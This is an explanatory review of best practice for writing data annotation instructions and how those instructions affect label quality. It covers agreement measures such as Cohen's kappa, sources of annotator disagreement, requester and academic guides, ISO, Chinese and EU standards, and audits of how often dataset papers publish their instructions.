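# Best practice for annotation instructions and its effect on label quality

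## What are annotation instructions, and how is label quality measured?

Data annotation means adding labels, ratings or text to data so that people can use it to train AI systems, test them, or do research. Annotators draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs, choose the better of two chatbot answers, and write captions for videos. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) groups such jobs into labelling, evaluation and production. Annotators often do not know the people who want the data, and the main link between them is the annotation instructions, a document that explains how to choose a label for each item. Research papers often call these instructions annotation guidelines.

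### A task with a rule missing

In a simple annotation task, annotators read comments from an online discussion and mark each one as toxic or not toxic, and a developer uses the labels to train a filter for a website's comment section. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) uses a common definition of toxic language, which covers anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would probably drive someone out of the discussion.

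If the instructions contain only that definition, two careful annotators can read it correctly and still label the same comment differently. For example, one Wikipedia editor finishes telling off another with the words "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous". One annotator decides the comment is not toxic because it criticises edits, which is what the discussion page is for. The other decides it is toxic because most people on the receiving end would feel insulted and some would leave. The definition has no rule for hostility towards something a person made, so each annotator has to invent one.

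The comment is real. For *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) had master's students in data science re-label 1,983 Wikipedia comments, most of them five times. They reviewed 60 comments on which the five annotators had split three to two. In 12 of these, the hostility was aimed at something other than a person, and in 5 the toxic words were in a quotation. The instructions were more detailed than the definition above and included a category for targets that are neither a person nor a group, but the annotators still disagreed about whether such comments counted as insults.

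Swearing leaves a similar gap in instructions. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of research on software developers' conversations, gives the example of a developer calling a technical chore a "pain in the ass", which is toxic under some instructions but ordinary grumbling to many readers. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) handles this by separately asking whether a comment is toxic only because of its inappropriate words. Requesters can keep closing gaps this way without ever closing them all. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that ideal instructions would settle every possible item, but real ones only come close, and annotators use personal judgement for the rest.

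### Who writes the instructions and who reads them

The requester, the person or team that designs the task and pays for it, usually writes the instructions. A careful requester first runs a pilot, a small trial round of labelling, and revises the instructions where annotators have trouble. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) recommend that experts or project managers do the first pilot rounds themselves, but caution that these people may rely on knowledge they never wrote down. Someone who has thought about toxicity for a year already knows how to label an insult to somebody's edits, and so may not notice that the instructions lack a rule for it. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend using the annotators who will do the real work for the later pilot rounds.

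Those annotators may be subject experts, students, contractors, crowdworkers (people who take small paid tasks through an online platform) or, increasingly, language models. The guidance they get varies widely in form and length. The students who labelled comments for Schouten and colleagues did two practice batches and met after each one to get feedback and ask questions. Instructions for complex projects often run to many pages, while crowdsourcing instructions are usually short enough to fit on the annotation screen. In an extreme case, a whistleblower in 2021 shared 300 pages of content rules that Facebook's moderators used.

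Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the best-known crowdwork platform, opened in late 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job for years, reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had signed up at one point. Tasks typically paid a few cents. Workers normally did not know what larger project a task belonged to, as Wu and Quinn (2017) point out in *Confusing the Crowd*, so they could not work out an unclear rule from its purpose.

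Workers' pay also depended on the instructions. Amazon left it to requesters to approve each piece of work and pay for it within 30 days. Its terms of use described the site as a venue and Amazon as uninvolved in dealings between requesters and workers, so workers had little recourse in a dispute. Wu and Quinn describe the instructions as an informal contract because they were the only explicit statement of what the requester wanted. A worker who marked the comment about ridiculous edits as harmless could lose the payment if the requester thought it toxic, even if the instructions didn't say how to label such comments.

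### Accuracy and agreement

The most direct measure of label quality is accuracy, the share of an annotator's labels that match gold labels. Gold labels are those the requester treats as correct, usually because experts set them. Requesters often mix gold items with ordinary ones, then retrain or drop annotators who get too many wrong. During quality assurance (checking and correcting finished labels), someone can also inspect a sample and divide the number of label errors by the number of items inspected. A label error is a label that is wrong by the task's own definition, such as marking "thanks, that fixed it" as toxic, which is wrong however the definition is read.

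Gold labels have two limits. They cover only some items, since a full set would make annotation unnecessary. And an expert who labels the comment about the edits has to fill the same gap as everyone else, so the gold label is one more interpretation, though a more authoritative one.

Most projects therefore measure agreement, which needs no gold labels. Raw agreement is the percentage of items to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters annotators who would often match by luck, and it flatters them most when one label is much commoner than the other. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

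κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed proportion of agreement, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance if each annotator assigned labels at their usual rates without looking at the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Two annotators each label 100 comments and agree on 80. What that is worth depends on how often they use each label:

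| | Each marks 50 of 100 "not toxic" | Each marks 80 of 100 "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "not toxic" | 40 | 70 |
| Both choose "toxic" | 40 | 10 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| Raw agreement (pₒ) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement (pₑ) | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.375 |

With an even split, two annotators labeling blindly would both choose "not toxic" a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both choose "toxic" another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. With the lopsided split, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. The lower kappa reflects weaker agreement about which comments are toxic. In the lopsided case, at least one annotator called 30 comments toxic, and both did for only 10 of them, compared with 40 out of 60 in the even case.

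Kappa can also be low when annotators agree on almost every item. If two annotators each flag one comment out of 100, and they pick different ones, raw agreement is 98% but kappa is slightly below zero. For more than two annotators, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, which also compare observed agreement with chance. Harvey and colleagues note that critics have found unrealistic assumptions in all of these measures.

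There is no fixed agreement score above which labels count as reliable. One widely used scale calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", while Krippendorff regarded labels with an alpha below 0.667 as unreliable. Klie and colleagues consider all such boundaries arbitrary, with no theoretical foundation. Agreement on toxicity tends to be low by any of these standards. Pachinger and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.57. Schouten and colleagues used three annotators per language and found a Fleiss' kappa of between 0.32 and 0.60 on whether a comment was toxic at all.

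### Why agreement is not validity

Validity is whether the labels capture the concept they are meant to capture. Labels can have very high agreement without being valid. If a requester tells annotators to mark a comment as toxic whenever it contains a word from a list of swear words, they will hardly ever disagree, but they will flag a developer swearing about a tiresome chore and miss every politely worded insult. More generally, Harvey and colleagues note that annotators may agree because they share a misunderstanding, or because they all follow the same ambiguous instructions in the same way. Reliability is usually described as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

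Trying to raise agreement can reduce validity. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher whose team had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping. The team labelled larger chunks of text because this raised agreement, but it could then no longer count how often a lawyer had repeated an insinuation.

Low agreement does not prove that labels are bad. Schouten and colleagues had their annotators review 47 English comments and explain why they had differed about what each comment implied. Mistakes accounted for between 2% and 21% of the comments, depending on the question. Many of the other differences were between answers that could all be correct at once, or involved readings that the other annotators accepted as defensible. The study probably understates the annotators' mistakes, because they were judging their own disagreements, and only on comments where they already agreed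 about the basic questions. A kappa score alone could not have separated the mistakes from the other differences.

### Five sources of annotation problems

How a requester should respond to a bad score depends on its cause. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes, based on a review of 132 publications and a small set of interviews. The definitions and remedies below are theirs, and the examples apply them to the comment task.

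| Source | What has gone wrong | Example | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | The instructions exempt harmless swearing, and a tired annotator flags it anyway | Retrain annotators, give them feedback, or filter them out |
| Ambiguity | The instructions contain too little information to settle the label | No rule for insults to someone's edits | Improve the instructions; refine the set of labels |
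| Impossibility | The item contains too little information to settle the label | A reply to a comment that the annotator cannot see | Re-process or filter the data |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on the annotator's values, beliefs or opinions | Whether mockery of a politician is fair comment | Improve the instructions; refine the set of labels |
| Annotator identity | The annotator is not from the population the task needs | A chatbot answers where the requester wanted a person's reaction | Filter annotators |

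Better instructions are listed as a remedy only for ambiguity and subjectivity. The remedy for ambiguity is to write the missing rule. Subjectivity is harder to address, because people differ in what they find offensive before they read any instructions. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey in which the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for other participants, other factors being equal. Röttger and colleagues argue that a requester has to decide what the labels are for. A company that enforces a content policy wants *prescriptive* annotation, in which everyone applies one view written into the instructions. A researcher who studies opinion wants *descriptive* annotation, which asks for each annotator's own view and treats disagreement as a finding. Even strict instructions discourage personal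 judgement without removing it.

The category of error is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. An annotator who overlooks a rule on page 30 has made an error by definition, but a shorter document might have prevented it. Retraining the annotator would not fix the document's length.

In practice, annotators disagree for a mix of reasons. Pachinger and colleagues examined 60 comments on which annotators had disagreed. Of these, 46 involved a subjective element, 4 lacked context, and 11 had a clear right answer that some annotators had missed. Annotators also disagreed about spam and about toxic remarks that people made about themselves, and a sentence in the instructions could settle how to label either.

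Harvey and colleagues suggest some simple ways to tell the sources of disagreement apart. Requesters can give annotators the same items again some weeks later. Annotators who hold a steady view should repeat their labels, which helps to separate subjectivity from ambiguity or carelessness. Requesters can also let annotators mark an item as impossible to label, which shows where the data are at fault. Requesters who don't separate the sources tend to blame the workers. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which annotation managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

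### What "established best practice" can mean

People who call advice on writing instructions established may mean that someone has published it in a guide for requesters or a textbook, or that most requesters follow it. They may also mean that a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has issued it as a formal standard.

Klie and colleagues found plenty of published advice on managing annotation quality, but it was scattered across many sources and hard to consult. They also found that papers introducing datasets rarely mention some of the recommended steps, such as pilots. Formal standards for language data exist, but those they looked for were hard to find or cost money, and they came across no explicit recommendations on quality management in them.

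Klie and colleagues count a method as good practice if well-regarded books recommend it or the community has adopted it, which combines two of these meanings. They acknowledge that neither proves the method works, because few studies have thoroughly measured how such methods affect quality, time or agreement.

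## What guides and formal standards exist for writing annotation instructions?

Requesters on crowdwork platforms, academics and standards bodies have all published advice on writing annotation instructions. The requesters' advice is the most concrete, and most of it is free to read.

### Requesters' guides

Amazon advises MTurk requesters in its documentation to write each task with a relative or friend in mind, because requesters tend to assume that workers share their expertise and very few do. If requesters have doubts about a task, Amazon suggests they have the friend try to finish it without further explanation. It also recommends adding an optional feedback box and posting a small batch first, so that a mistake doesn't ruin thousands of dollars' worth of work. Amazon says little about the text of the instructions beyond warning against highly technical language, and it does not go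 into what they should contain.

ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, gave more specific advice in a guide for journalists from about 2010. Workers could not ask questions during a task, so ProPublica called for "crystal-clear and detailed instructions" and warned that any ambiguity would raise the error rate. It told requesters to explain how they would review the work and what the project's goal was, so that workers could solve problems themselves. It also suggested a trial on someone who knows little about the subject.

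ProPublica had learned about missing rules from its own project on federal stimulus money. In at least 400 cases, the government's data identified a company only by its DUNS number, a business identifier. Workers had to look up each number on a website and copy the company's name and ZIP code into a form. Nobody had planned for numbers missing from the database, so workers typed entries like "error" and "no zip code listed" in the company name box. The next time, ProPublica gave workers a way to report a failed lookup.

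Testing the instructions on a friend will reveal jargon or a confusing form, but probably not a missing rule. A missing rule shows up only when several people label the same comment in a small first batch and someone compares their answers. Rare cases, such as an unlisted DUNS number, need a larger trial. ProPublica recommended a trial of 100 to 200 tasks before a very large project.

ProPublica also told journalists not to use MTurk for tasks with more than one correct answer. That rules out much of what AI developers now ask annotators to do, such as rating toxicity or choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

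### The seven rules

In 2017, Wu and Quinn compared advice of this kind and found seven recurring rules. They started with an older best-practice guide from Amazon because they thought Amazon had a particularly strong interest in clear tasks. They then added ProPublica's guide, the MTurk blog, tips from Crowdsource.com, a guide by the blogger Edwin Chen, and long forum posts by requesters and workers.

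The table gives an example of each rule. The format example comes from CloudResearch, a company that recruits participants for online studies, and the examples for tools and rejection are based on ProPublica's DUNS project. The other examples apply the rules to labelling comments as toxic.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Use bullets for steps, data items or rules | Put each exemption (quotations, harmless swearing) on its own line, not in one long paragraph |
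| Define the criteria and the meaning of each input concretely | "Mark a comment as toxic if it insults a person or something that person made" |
| State any formatting requirements | Ask for four to six sentences, not "a paragraph" |
| Say how to do the task, including any tools | "Look up the number on the DUNS website and copy the company's name into the first box" |
| Use examples to show what you expect | "Toxic: 'your edits are ridiculous'. Not toxic: 'your edit broke the link'" |
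| Explain how you will decide whether to accept work, and which errors lead to rejection | "We will reject work only if there is evidence of cheating" |
| Make sure workers can answer every question, whatever they answered to the others | If the form asks who the target of the insult is, include "no insult" for people who chose "not toxic" |

Most of these rules help workers understand the task, but the rule on rejection also protects their pay. McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Taking a HIT*, studied 437 comments that workers had posted about MTurk's participation agreement. They identified rejected work as a major risk for workers, and unclear instructions as one cause of unfair rejections. Amazon's current documentation covers only what requesters should do after rejecting work, which is to tell the worker exactly what was wrong, since "incorrect" teaches them nothing. Under the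 rule that Wu and Quinn found, requesters give the criteria for rejection in advance, when workers can still use them. It was the only one of the seven rules that most of the requesters they sampled ignored.

Wu and Quinn did not regard the rules as universal. A survey has no correct answers to illustrate, and a task that fits in one sentence does not need bullets. They also noted that there was little evidence on how particular design choices affected results. Seven rules recur across many guides, but this is weak support for them because the guides were not independent. ProPublica, for example, based much of its guide on the research and advice of one computer scientist, Panos Ipeirotis, and sent beginners to Amazon's own resources.

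The rules also leave the hardest decisions to the writer. A requester can follow all seven and still write instructions that don't cover insults to someone's edits.

The comparison did not cover guides about pay and ethics. For example, Turkopticon (2014) hosts guidelines under which academic requesters should not require workers' real names or email addresses. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) describe academic practice on MTurk as a mixture of studies on data quality and heuristics that language researchers pass among themselves.

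### Academic guides

Linguists were annotating text long before MTurk opened, usually with small groups of trained annotators. *Toward a 'Science' of Annotation* (Hovy, 2007), a set of slides on this kind of work, divides a project into seven questions, from choosing the texts to distributing the result. Writing the instructions, which Hovy calls the manual, belongs to the second question, how to turn a theory into choices an annotator can make. He calls writing the manual "non-trivial" and leaves much about it open, including whether the theory's own experts should write it or are exactly the wrong people to do so.

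Hovy describes two ways for instructions to fail. If they are too vague, annotators develop their own patterns of thought and drift from the gold labels in different directions. If they are too exhaustive, annotators look up answers and stop interpreting the text. The second failure is harder to detect, because annotators who look everything up will agree with one another. Hovy asks how anyone could tell whether a group agrees because it is overtrained or because the task is easy.

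When a theory is too controversial for annotators to apply consistently, he also suggests that the requester replace its terms with more neutral ones. PropBank, a collection of sentences labelled for who did what to whom, uses numbered roles such as "arg0" and "arg1" instead of disputed terms such as "agent" and "patient", and users can translate the numbers into the theory they prefer. A requester who wants comments labelled could similarly ask whether a comment insults a person's work, and let users of the data decide whether that is toxic.

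Hovy and Julia Lavid published a fuller account of good practice in 2010. According to Klie and colleagues, they stress selecting and training annotators and using agreement to check the result. Two later books cover the process for people who build machine learning systems. *Natural Language Annotation for Machine Learning*, by James Pustejovsky and Amber Stubbs, explains at length how to develop the set of labels and the instructions, but Klie and colleagues find that it has little depth on quality management apart from agreement. The most detailed treatment of quality management they found is in Robert Monarch's *Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), though it concentrates on measuring the quality of labels after annotators have produced them.

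With crowdsourcing, linguists could no longer train annotators in person. Sabou, Bontcheva and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Corpus Annotation through Crowdsourcing* that practices for managing expert annotators were well understood, but that the community "still lacks" an equivalent for crowdsourcing. They proposed a set of practices, based on their own projects and a review of others, that runs from choosing a platform to combining the answers.

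Sabou and colleagues advise requesters to break a problem into pieces so simple that a person with minimal training can do each one from a compact set of instructions. For example, a project that marks names in news articles could ask one group of workers to find only people and another to find only places. This costs more, because workers read the same text several times, but the instructions for each job can be short and still complete. They also report a rule of thumb from expert annotation that annotators should choose from at most ten labels, and ideally no more than seven. Most of the crowdsourced classification tasks they reviewed had between two and five.

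Some of their advice is based on measured results. In one project they cite, workers who only had to click a button chose the right label 55% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75% after the requesters added a question with a checkable answer, which forced workers to read the text. In another project, the same change cut invalid responses from 48% to 2.5%. Both results concern carelessness and cheating, so they do not show that better wording helps workers who are already trying.

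Guides for particular fields tend to be more procedural. Fuoli, in *A step-wise method for annotating appraisal*, sets out seven steps for labelling evaluative language, the first of which is to write a manual for the specific context. Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, wrote one of the most recent general guides. They work mostly at TETIS, a research unit in Montpellier, and their examples are news articles about animal diseases. They recommend the following steps:

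1. Write a first version of the instructions with short, clear definitions of the labels, and include an "I don't know" label so that nobody has to force an unclear article into the wrong category.
2. Have at least two experts separately label a representative sample of perhaps 40 to 50 articles, without seeing each other's answers.
3. Calculate kappa, discuss the disagreements, and then revise the definitions, add labels or merge them.
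4. Have the same experts repeat the exercise with the revised instructions. Two rounds are usually enough.
5. Finalise the instructions when agreement is satisfactory, and later publish them in the same repository as the labels.

This procedure would probably expose the gap about insults to someone's edits, since two experts who filled it differently would disagree and have to discuss it. It is a weaker test of whether non-experts can follow the document, as intended, because only experts try it, and by the second round they have already discussed the difficult cases with one another. That discussion could raise their agreement even if the new wording is no clearer to other people.

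The guide's threshold for stopping is also shaky. Boudoua and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.6 as acceptable and 0.9 as perfect, and recommend a minimum of 0.8. A sample of 50 articles is too small to distinguish these values reliably. If two experts use two labels equally often and agree on 45 of 50 articles, kappa is exactly 0.80. The standard error is about 0.085, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.63 to 0.97, which covers nearly the whole range from acceptable to perfect on the guide's scale.

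### International standards

The older formal standards concern language resources, which are collections of text and speech together with their annotations. The European Union funded the Expert Advisory Group on Language Engineering Standards (EAGLES), which began in 1993. ISO later assigned the subject to a subcommittee, ISO/TC 37/SC 4. Klie and colleagues list both among several large efforts to set standards for creating such resources.

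The ISO subcommittee's work on annotation was largely about notation. Its criteria, listed in Hovy's slides, include independence from any one medium, separable layers of annotation and ease of processing by computer. A typical product is the definition of "stand-off annotation", which means storing labels in a separate file from the text they describe. Rules like this let one team's software read another team's labels, but they don't affect whether annotators understand what the labels mean.

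ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) came closer to covering instructions in July 2024 with ISO/IEC 5259-4, the fourth part of their series *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024). Part 4 describes a process for managing data quality. According to the introduction, the market for labelling services had become mature enough to justify international standards. The four-page clause on labelling covers principles, methods, participants' roles, task assignment, and the checking and revision of results.

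One subclause, "Labelling specifications", is the natural place for advice on instructions. It takes up less than a page, according to the contents list, and its text is available only in the paid edition. The free preview ends before the clause on labelling, but it includes the general principles that organisations should document their progress and protect the health and well-being of annotators. It also includes the definition of data quality used throughout the series, under which data have quality if they meet the organisation's own requirements for a specified context. A standard built on that definition can require an organisation to write its requirements down, but it can't be used to determine whether a definition of toxicity, for example, is a good one.

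The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) approved ISO/IEC's text without changes on 18 May 2025, as EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025. The standards bodies of its member countries, which include the United Kingdom and Türkiye as well as EU states, had to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards by November 2025. Companies can still choose whether to use it.

### Chinese standards

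China has published more on the content of instructions than any other country whose standards appear here. Its national standard on labelling, *Artificial intelligence* (2023; GB/T 42755-2023), uses the term "labeling task description" for the document that tells annotators what to do. According to a note to the definition, this document usually covers the task, the labelling method, positive and negative examples, and the method and measure for accepting finished work. These items are close to three of the seven rules that Wu and Quinn collected from American requesters. However, the note describes what is usual and does not set a requirement, and the public English preview gives only the headings of the later sections on preparing and performing the task.

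A second national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, covers annotation for generative AI. China issued the final version in April 2025. In October 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a translation of the April 2024 draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). CSET noted that it had not seen a public copy of the final text, which may differ from the draft in its details.

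The draft has a section on "annotation rules", its term for instructions. These must contain at least the objectives, data formats, methods and quality indicators. Organisations must write separate instructions for data that teach a model to do a task and data that make its answers safer. For ordinary tasks, the instructions must include positive and negative examples. They must also include examples of unsafe content and of labels that break the rules, so that annotators can recognise both. Annotators must pass an assessment that covers their understanding of the instructions before they start work. CSET points out that "safety" here includes censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule, so some of these instructions are meant to enforce a political line.

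An appendix gives pairs of good and bad answers as examples. In one, a user asks how to run a red light safely. The good answer explains that doing so is illegal and dangerous, and the bad answer gives tips on avoiding cameras. Most readers could work out the principle from that pair. A second pair is less helpful. A user planning a trip to Beijing asks about the city, and the good answer praises its landmarks and culture for several paragraphs, while the bad answer is two short sentences. The appendix does not explain the difference, so an annotator might conclude that longer answers are better, although the document elsewhere lists verbosity as a flaw.

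The draft also has few provisions for improving instructions. If annotators disagree, a reviewer passes the item to an arbitrator, who makes the final decision and keeps a record. Nobody has to change the instructions as a result, although a report at the end of checking must recommend improvements. The draft does not require a pilot either. It relies mainly on rules, training and inspection. For example, if more than 5% of the safety labels in a batch break the rules, the organisation must discard the whole batch.

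Provinces have also begun to issue standards. Sichuan Province's *General Technical Requirements for Data Annotation in Artificial Intelligence* (DB51/T 3359-2026, dated 29 May 2026) applies to organisations in the province that label text, speech, images, video or combinations of them. Its catalogue entry lists annotation rules among the subjects covered but does not reproduce them.

### The EU AI Act

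The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates labelling only in general terms and has no rules on what annotation instructions should contain. Article 10 requires appropriate data governance for the datasets behind high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. This covers data-preparation operations "such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation". The datasets must also be free of errors as far as possible. Under a separate annex on technical documentation, providers must describe their labelling procedures where relevant, which is the closest the Act comes to requiring the instructions themselves.

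Under the Act's original timetable, Article 10 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Where the guidance agrees and conflicts

| Source | Year | Access | Advice on instructions | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
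| Amazon, MTurk best practices | Undated | Free | Write for a friend; avoid jargon; start with a small batch | None |
| ProPublica | About 2010 | Free | Be detailed; explain the goal and the review process; test on an outsider | Its own projects |
| Seven rules, from Wu and Quinn | 2017 | Free | Bullets, criteria, format, tools, examples, grounds for rejection, answerable questions | Repetition across guides, plus the researchers' own tests |
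| Hovy | 2007 | Free | Avoid both vagueness and exhaustiveness; don't fix the text too early | Agreement figures from a large project |
| Sabou and colleagues | 2014 | Free | Simplify the task so that short instructions are enough; run a pilot | Own experience and a review of other projects |
| Boudoua and colleagues | 2026 | Free | Short definitions; an "I don't know" label; two rounds of blind labelling | Colleagues' experience and earlier literature |
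| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | 2024 | Paid, free preview | A subclause of under a page on "labelling specifications" | None in the preview |
| GB/T 42755 | 2023 | Free preview | Task, method, positive and negative examples, acceptance criteria | None in the preview |
| GB/T 45674, draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation | 2024 (final 2025) | Draft free | Objectives, formats, methods, quality indicators, examples | None |
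| Sichuan Province, DB51/T 3359 | 2026 | Free catalogue entry | Includes annotation rules | None in the entry |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | 2024 | Free | None specific to instructions | Not applicable |

The most common advice, given by Amazon, ProPublica, Hovy, Sabou and colleagues, and Boudoua and colleagues, is to try a task out before the main round. Guides also widely agree that annotators need clear definitions. The Chinese standards and the seven rules that bloggers wrote for MTurk requesters both call for examples and a statement of how the requester will judge the work. The two lists may be similar simply because both record what any client would tell a contractor.

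The guides disagree most clearly about length. ProPublica tells requesters to give workers as much information as possible, while Sabou and colleagues recommend compact instructions. Wu and Quinn also think a task should not require workers to understand more than they need to complete it. In its guide to writing instructions, Appen, which sells annotation services, suggests using images or other media to save space and linking to a PDF when the text is very long. A PDF keeps the detail, but a worker paid a few cents per task has little reason to open it.

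Requesters can partly resolve this conflict by making the task smaller, where that is possible. Instructions for finding only people's names can be both short and complete. Toxicity is harder to divide because the difficult cases (quotations, jokes, insults to someone's work) can all appear in the same comment. Splitting them into separate questions would shorten each set of instructions, but workers would have to read every comment several times and the requester would have to pay for the extra reading.

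The sources also disagree about when agreement is high enough to start the main round. In the project that Hovy describes, two annotators had to agree on at least 90% of a trial sample. Boudoua and colleagues recommend a kappa of at least 0.8. The same labels can meet the first threshold but not the second. If two annotators each mark 80% of comments "not toxic" and agree on 90% of all comments, their kappa is only about 0.69. Klie and colleagues consider such cut-offs arbitrary.

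The guides also differ on who should test the instructions. Amazon and ProPublica recommend outsiders, while Boudoua and colleagues recommend experts. Experts are better at spotting wrong definitions and outsiders at spotting unreadable ones, so a careful requester would probably want both.

The free texts in the table leave some practical questions unanswered. None gives a maximum length for instructions or a number of examples to include. None explains whether examples should show typical cases, which are easy to understand, or borderline ones, where annotators need the help. The texts also don't explain which rule should take priority when two conflict, as when a quotation exempt from the toxicity rule contains an insult to another editor. Sabou and colleagues recommend improving a task between batches, but they do not explain what to do with labels that workers produced under the earlier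 wording.

The guides also don't cover whether annotators should apply the requester's view or give their own, a choice that Röttger and colleagues regard as basic. Most of the advice assumes that annotators should apply the requester's view, since a requester who announces grounds for rejection must already have a right answer in mind. Someone collecting opinions about what is offensive could follow every rule in the table above and still leave annotators unsure whether to give their own.

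## How far do dataset makers follow the guides and publish their instructions?

Researchers have mostly studied whether dataset makers follow the guides by reading papers that introduce datasets and recording what the teams reported doing. By this measure, few teams test their instructions or train their annotators, and most don't publish the instructions. Workers who looked at live MTurk tasks were much more positive about the instructions. Nearly all the evidence comes from academic datasets and MTurk, because companies rarely make their datasets public.

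### What dataset papers record

Klie and colleagues audited 591 papers that introduced text datasets. They took the papers from Papers With Code, a volunteer-maintained catalogue, and kept only those from leading language-processing venues. The dataset makers reported no human labelling in 277 of the papers. People labelled or wrote the text in 298, and only checked labels produced by software in the other 16.

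One of the researchers then graded the papers that involved human annotators:

- **Excellent (about 25%).** The team did most of what the literature recommends, such as working in rounds, training annotators, measuring agreement, estimating an error rate and inspecting labels throughout.
- **Sufficient (about 45%).** The team used some of these techniques, with at least some checking and manual inspection.
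- **Subpar (about 30%).** The team reported no agreement score, checking, inspection or error rate. At most, it collected several labels per item and combined them.

Klie and colleagues conclude that most of the papers show good or excellent quality management. But the grades did not depend on what the instructions contained. A team could give annotators a one-line definition of toxicity, with no rule for insults to someone's edits, and still earn a "sufficient" by measuring agreement and inspecting some of the labels. The counts of individual practices are more informative:

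| Practice | Share of papers that mention it |
|---|---|
| Measuring agreement | 52% |
| A separate step to check finished labels | 41% |
| Labelling in rounds, with improvements between them | 22% |
| A pilot | 22% |
| Training annotators | 18% |
| Estimating the error rate of the finished dataset | 18% |
| Refining the set of labels or the instructions | 10% |
| Getting feedback from annotators | 6% |

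The guides most often advise trying a task out before the main round, but only about one team in five mentioned doing so. Teams were much more likely to measure annotator agreement, which they can do after the labelling is finished, when fixing the instructions would mean relabelling the data. Only one paper mentioned training experts, who may not know a project's rules even if they know the subject well.

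About 60% of the teams described their labels, showed the annotation screen or published their instructions in some form. Even a short description of the labels counted towards this figure. Several other papers referred readers to an appendix or supplement that Klie and colleagues could not find.

The audit probably makes the field's practice look better than it is, because its sample favours popular datasets from selective venues and the grader chose the better grade when in doubt. It can also understate good practice, since a team that ran a pilot but didn't mention it counts as not having run one. The audit relied on a single annotator, who spent more than 100 hours on it and went over the papers several times. Klie and colleagues acknowledge that using only one annotator falls short of their own recommendations and blame limited time and money.

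### How often researchers publish their instructions

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit that covers more papers and directly checks whether the instructions are available. The team searched the main language-processing conferences and one journal from 2018 to 2025 for papers with terms such as "manual annotation" in the title or abstract. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read each paper and filled in a form with 26 fields. This produced records of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers. The team counted tasks separately because one paper may describe several, each with its own annotators and instructions.

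Instructions were available for 34.1% of the tasks, but researchers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% and how many items they labelled for 86.0%. They reported annotator training for 18.7%, almost the same share as Klie and colleagues found.

Differences in definition partly explain the gap between 34% and the earlier audit's 60%. Kunilovskaya and colleagues told the model not to count a task just because the paper described it in a paragraph. They also included tasks in which people only judged a model's output, which researchers document less thoroughly than tasks meant to create a dataset.

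To test the model, 12 people, from master's students to professors, labelled 72 tasks from 41 other papers and settled their disagreements by discussion. Averaged over all the fields, the model's agreement with these gold labels had an alpha of 0.606, about the same as the 0.585 between pairs of people working separately.

The field for instructions was one of the harder ones to label, partly because a reader must judge whether a document is complete enough. Two people gave the same answer for 66% of tasks (alpha 0.328), and the model matched the gold label for 72% (alpha 0.433). Both alphas are well below 0.667, the threshold under which Krippendorff considered labels unreliable. The human annotators were to answer "yes" only if someone could realistically repeat the labelling from the materials, but the model's prompt also accepted a broken link or a bare statement that the instructions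 were available. This looser rule may have raised the 34.1%.

The trend is more trustworthy than the level. The share of tasks with available instructions roughly doubled between the first and second halves of the period:

| What researchers reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions available | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Annotator training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Total number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% |
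| Whether annotators received pay | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| Checking or filtering labels afterwards | 28.1% | 23.9% |

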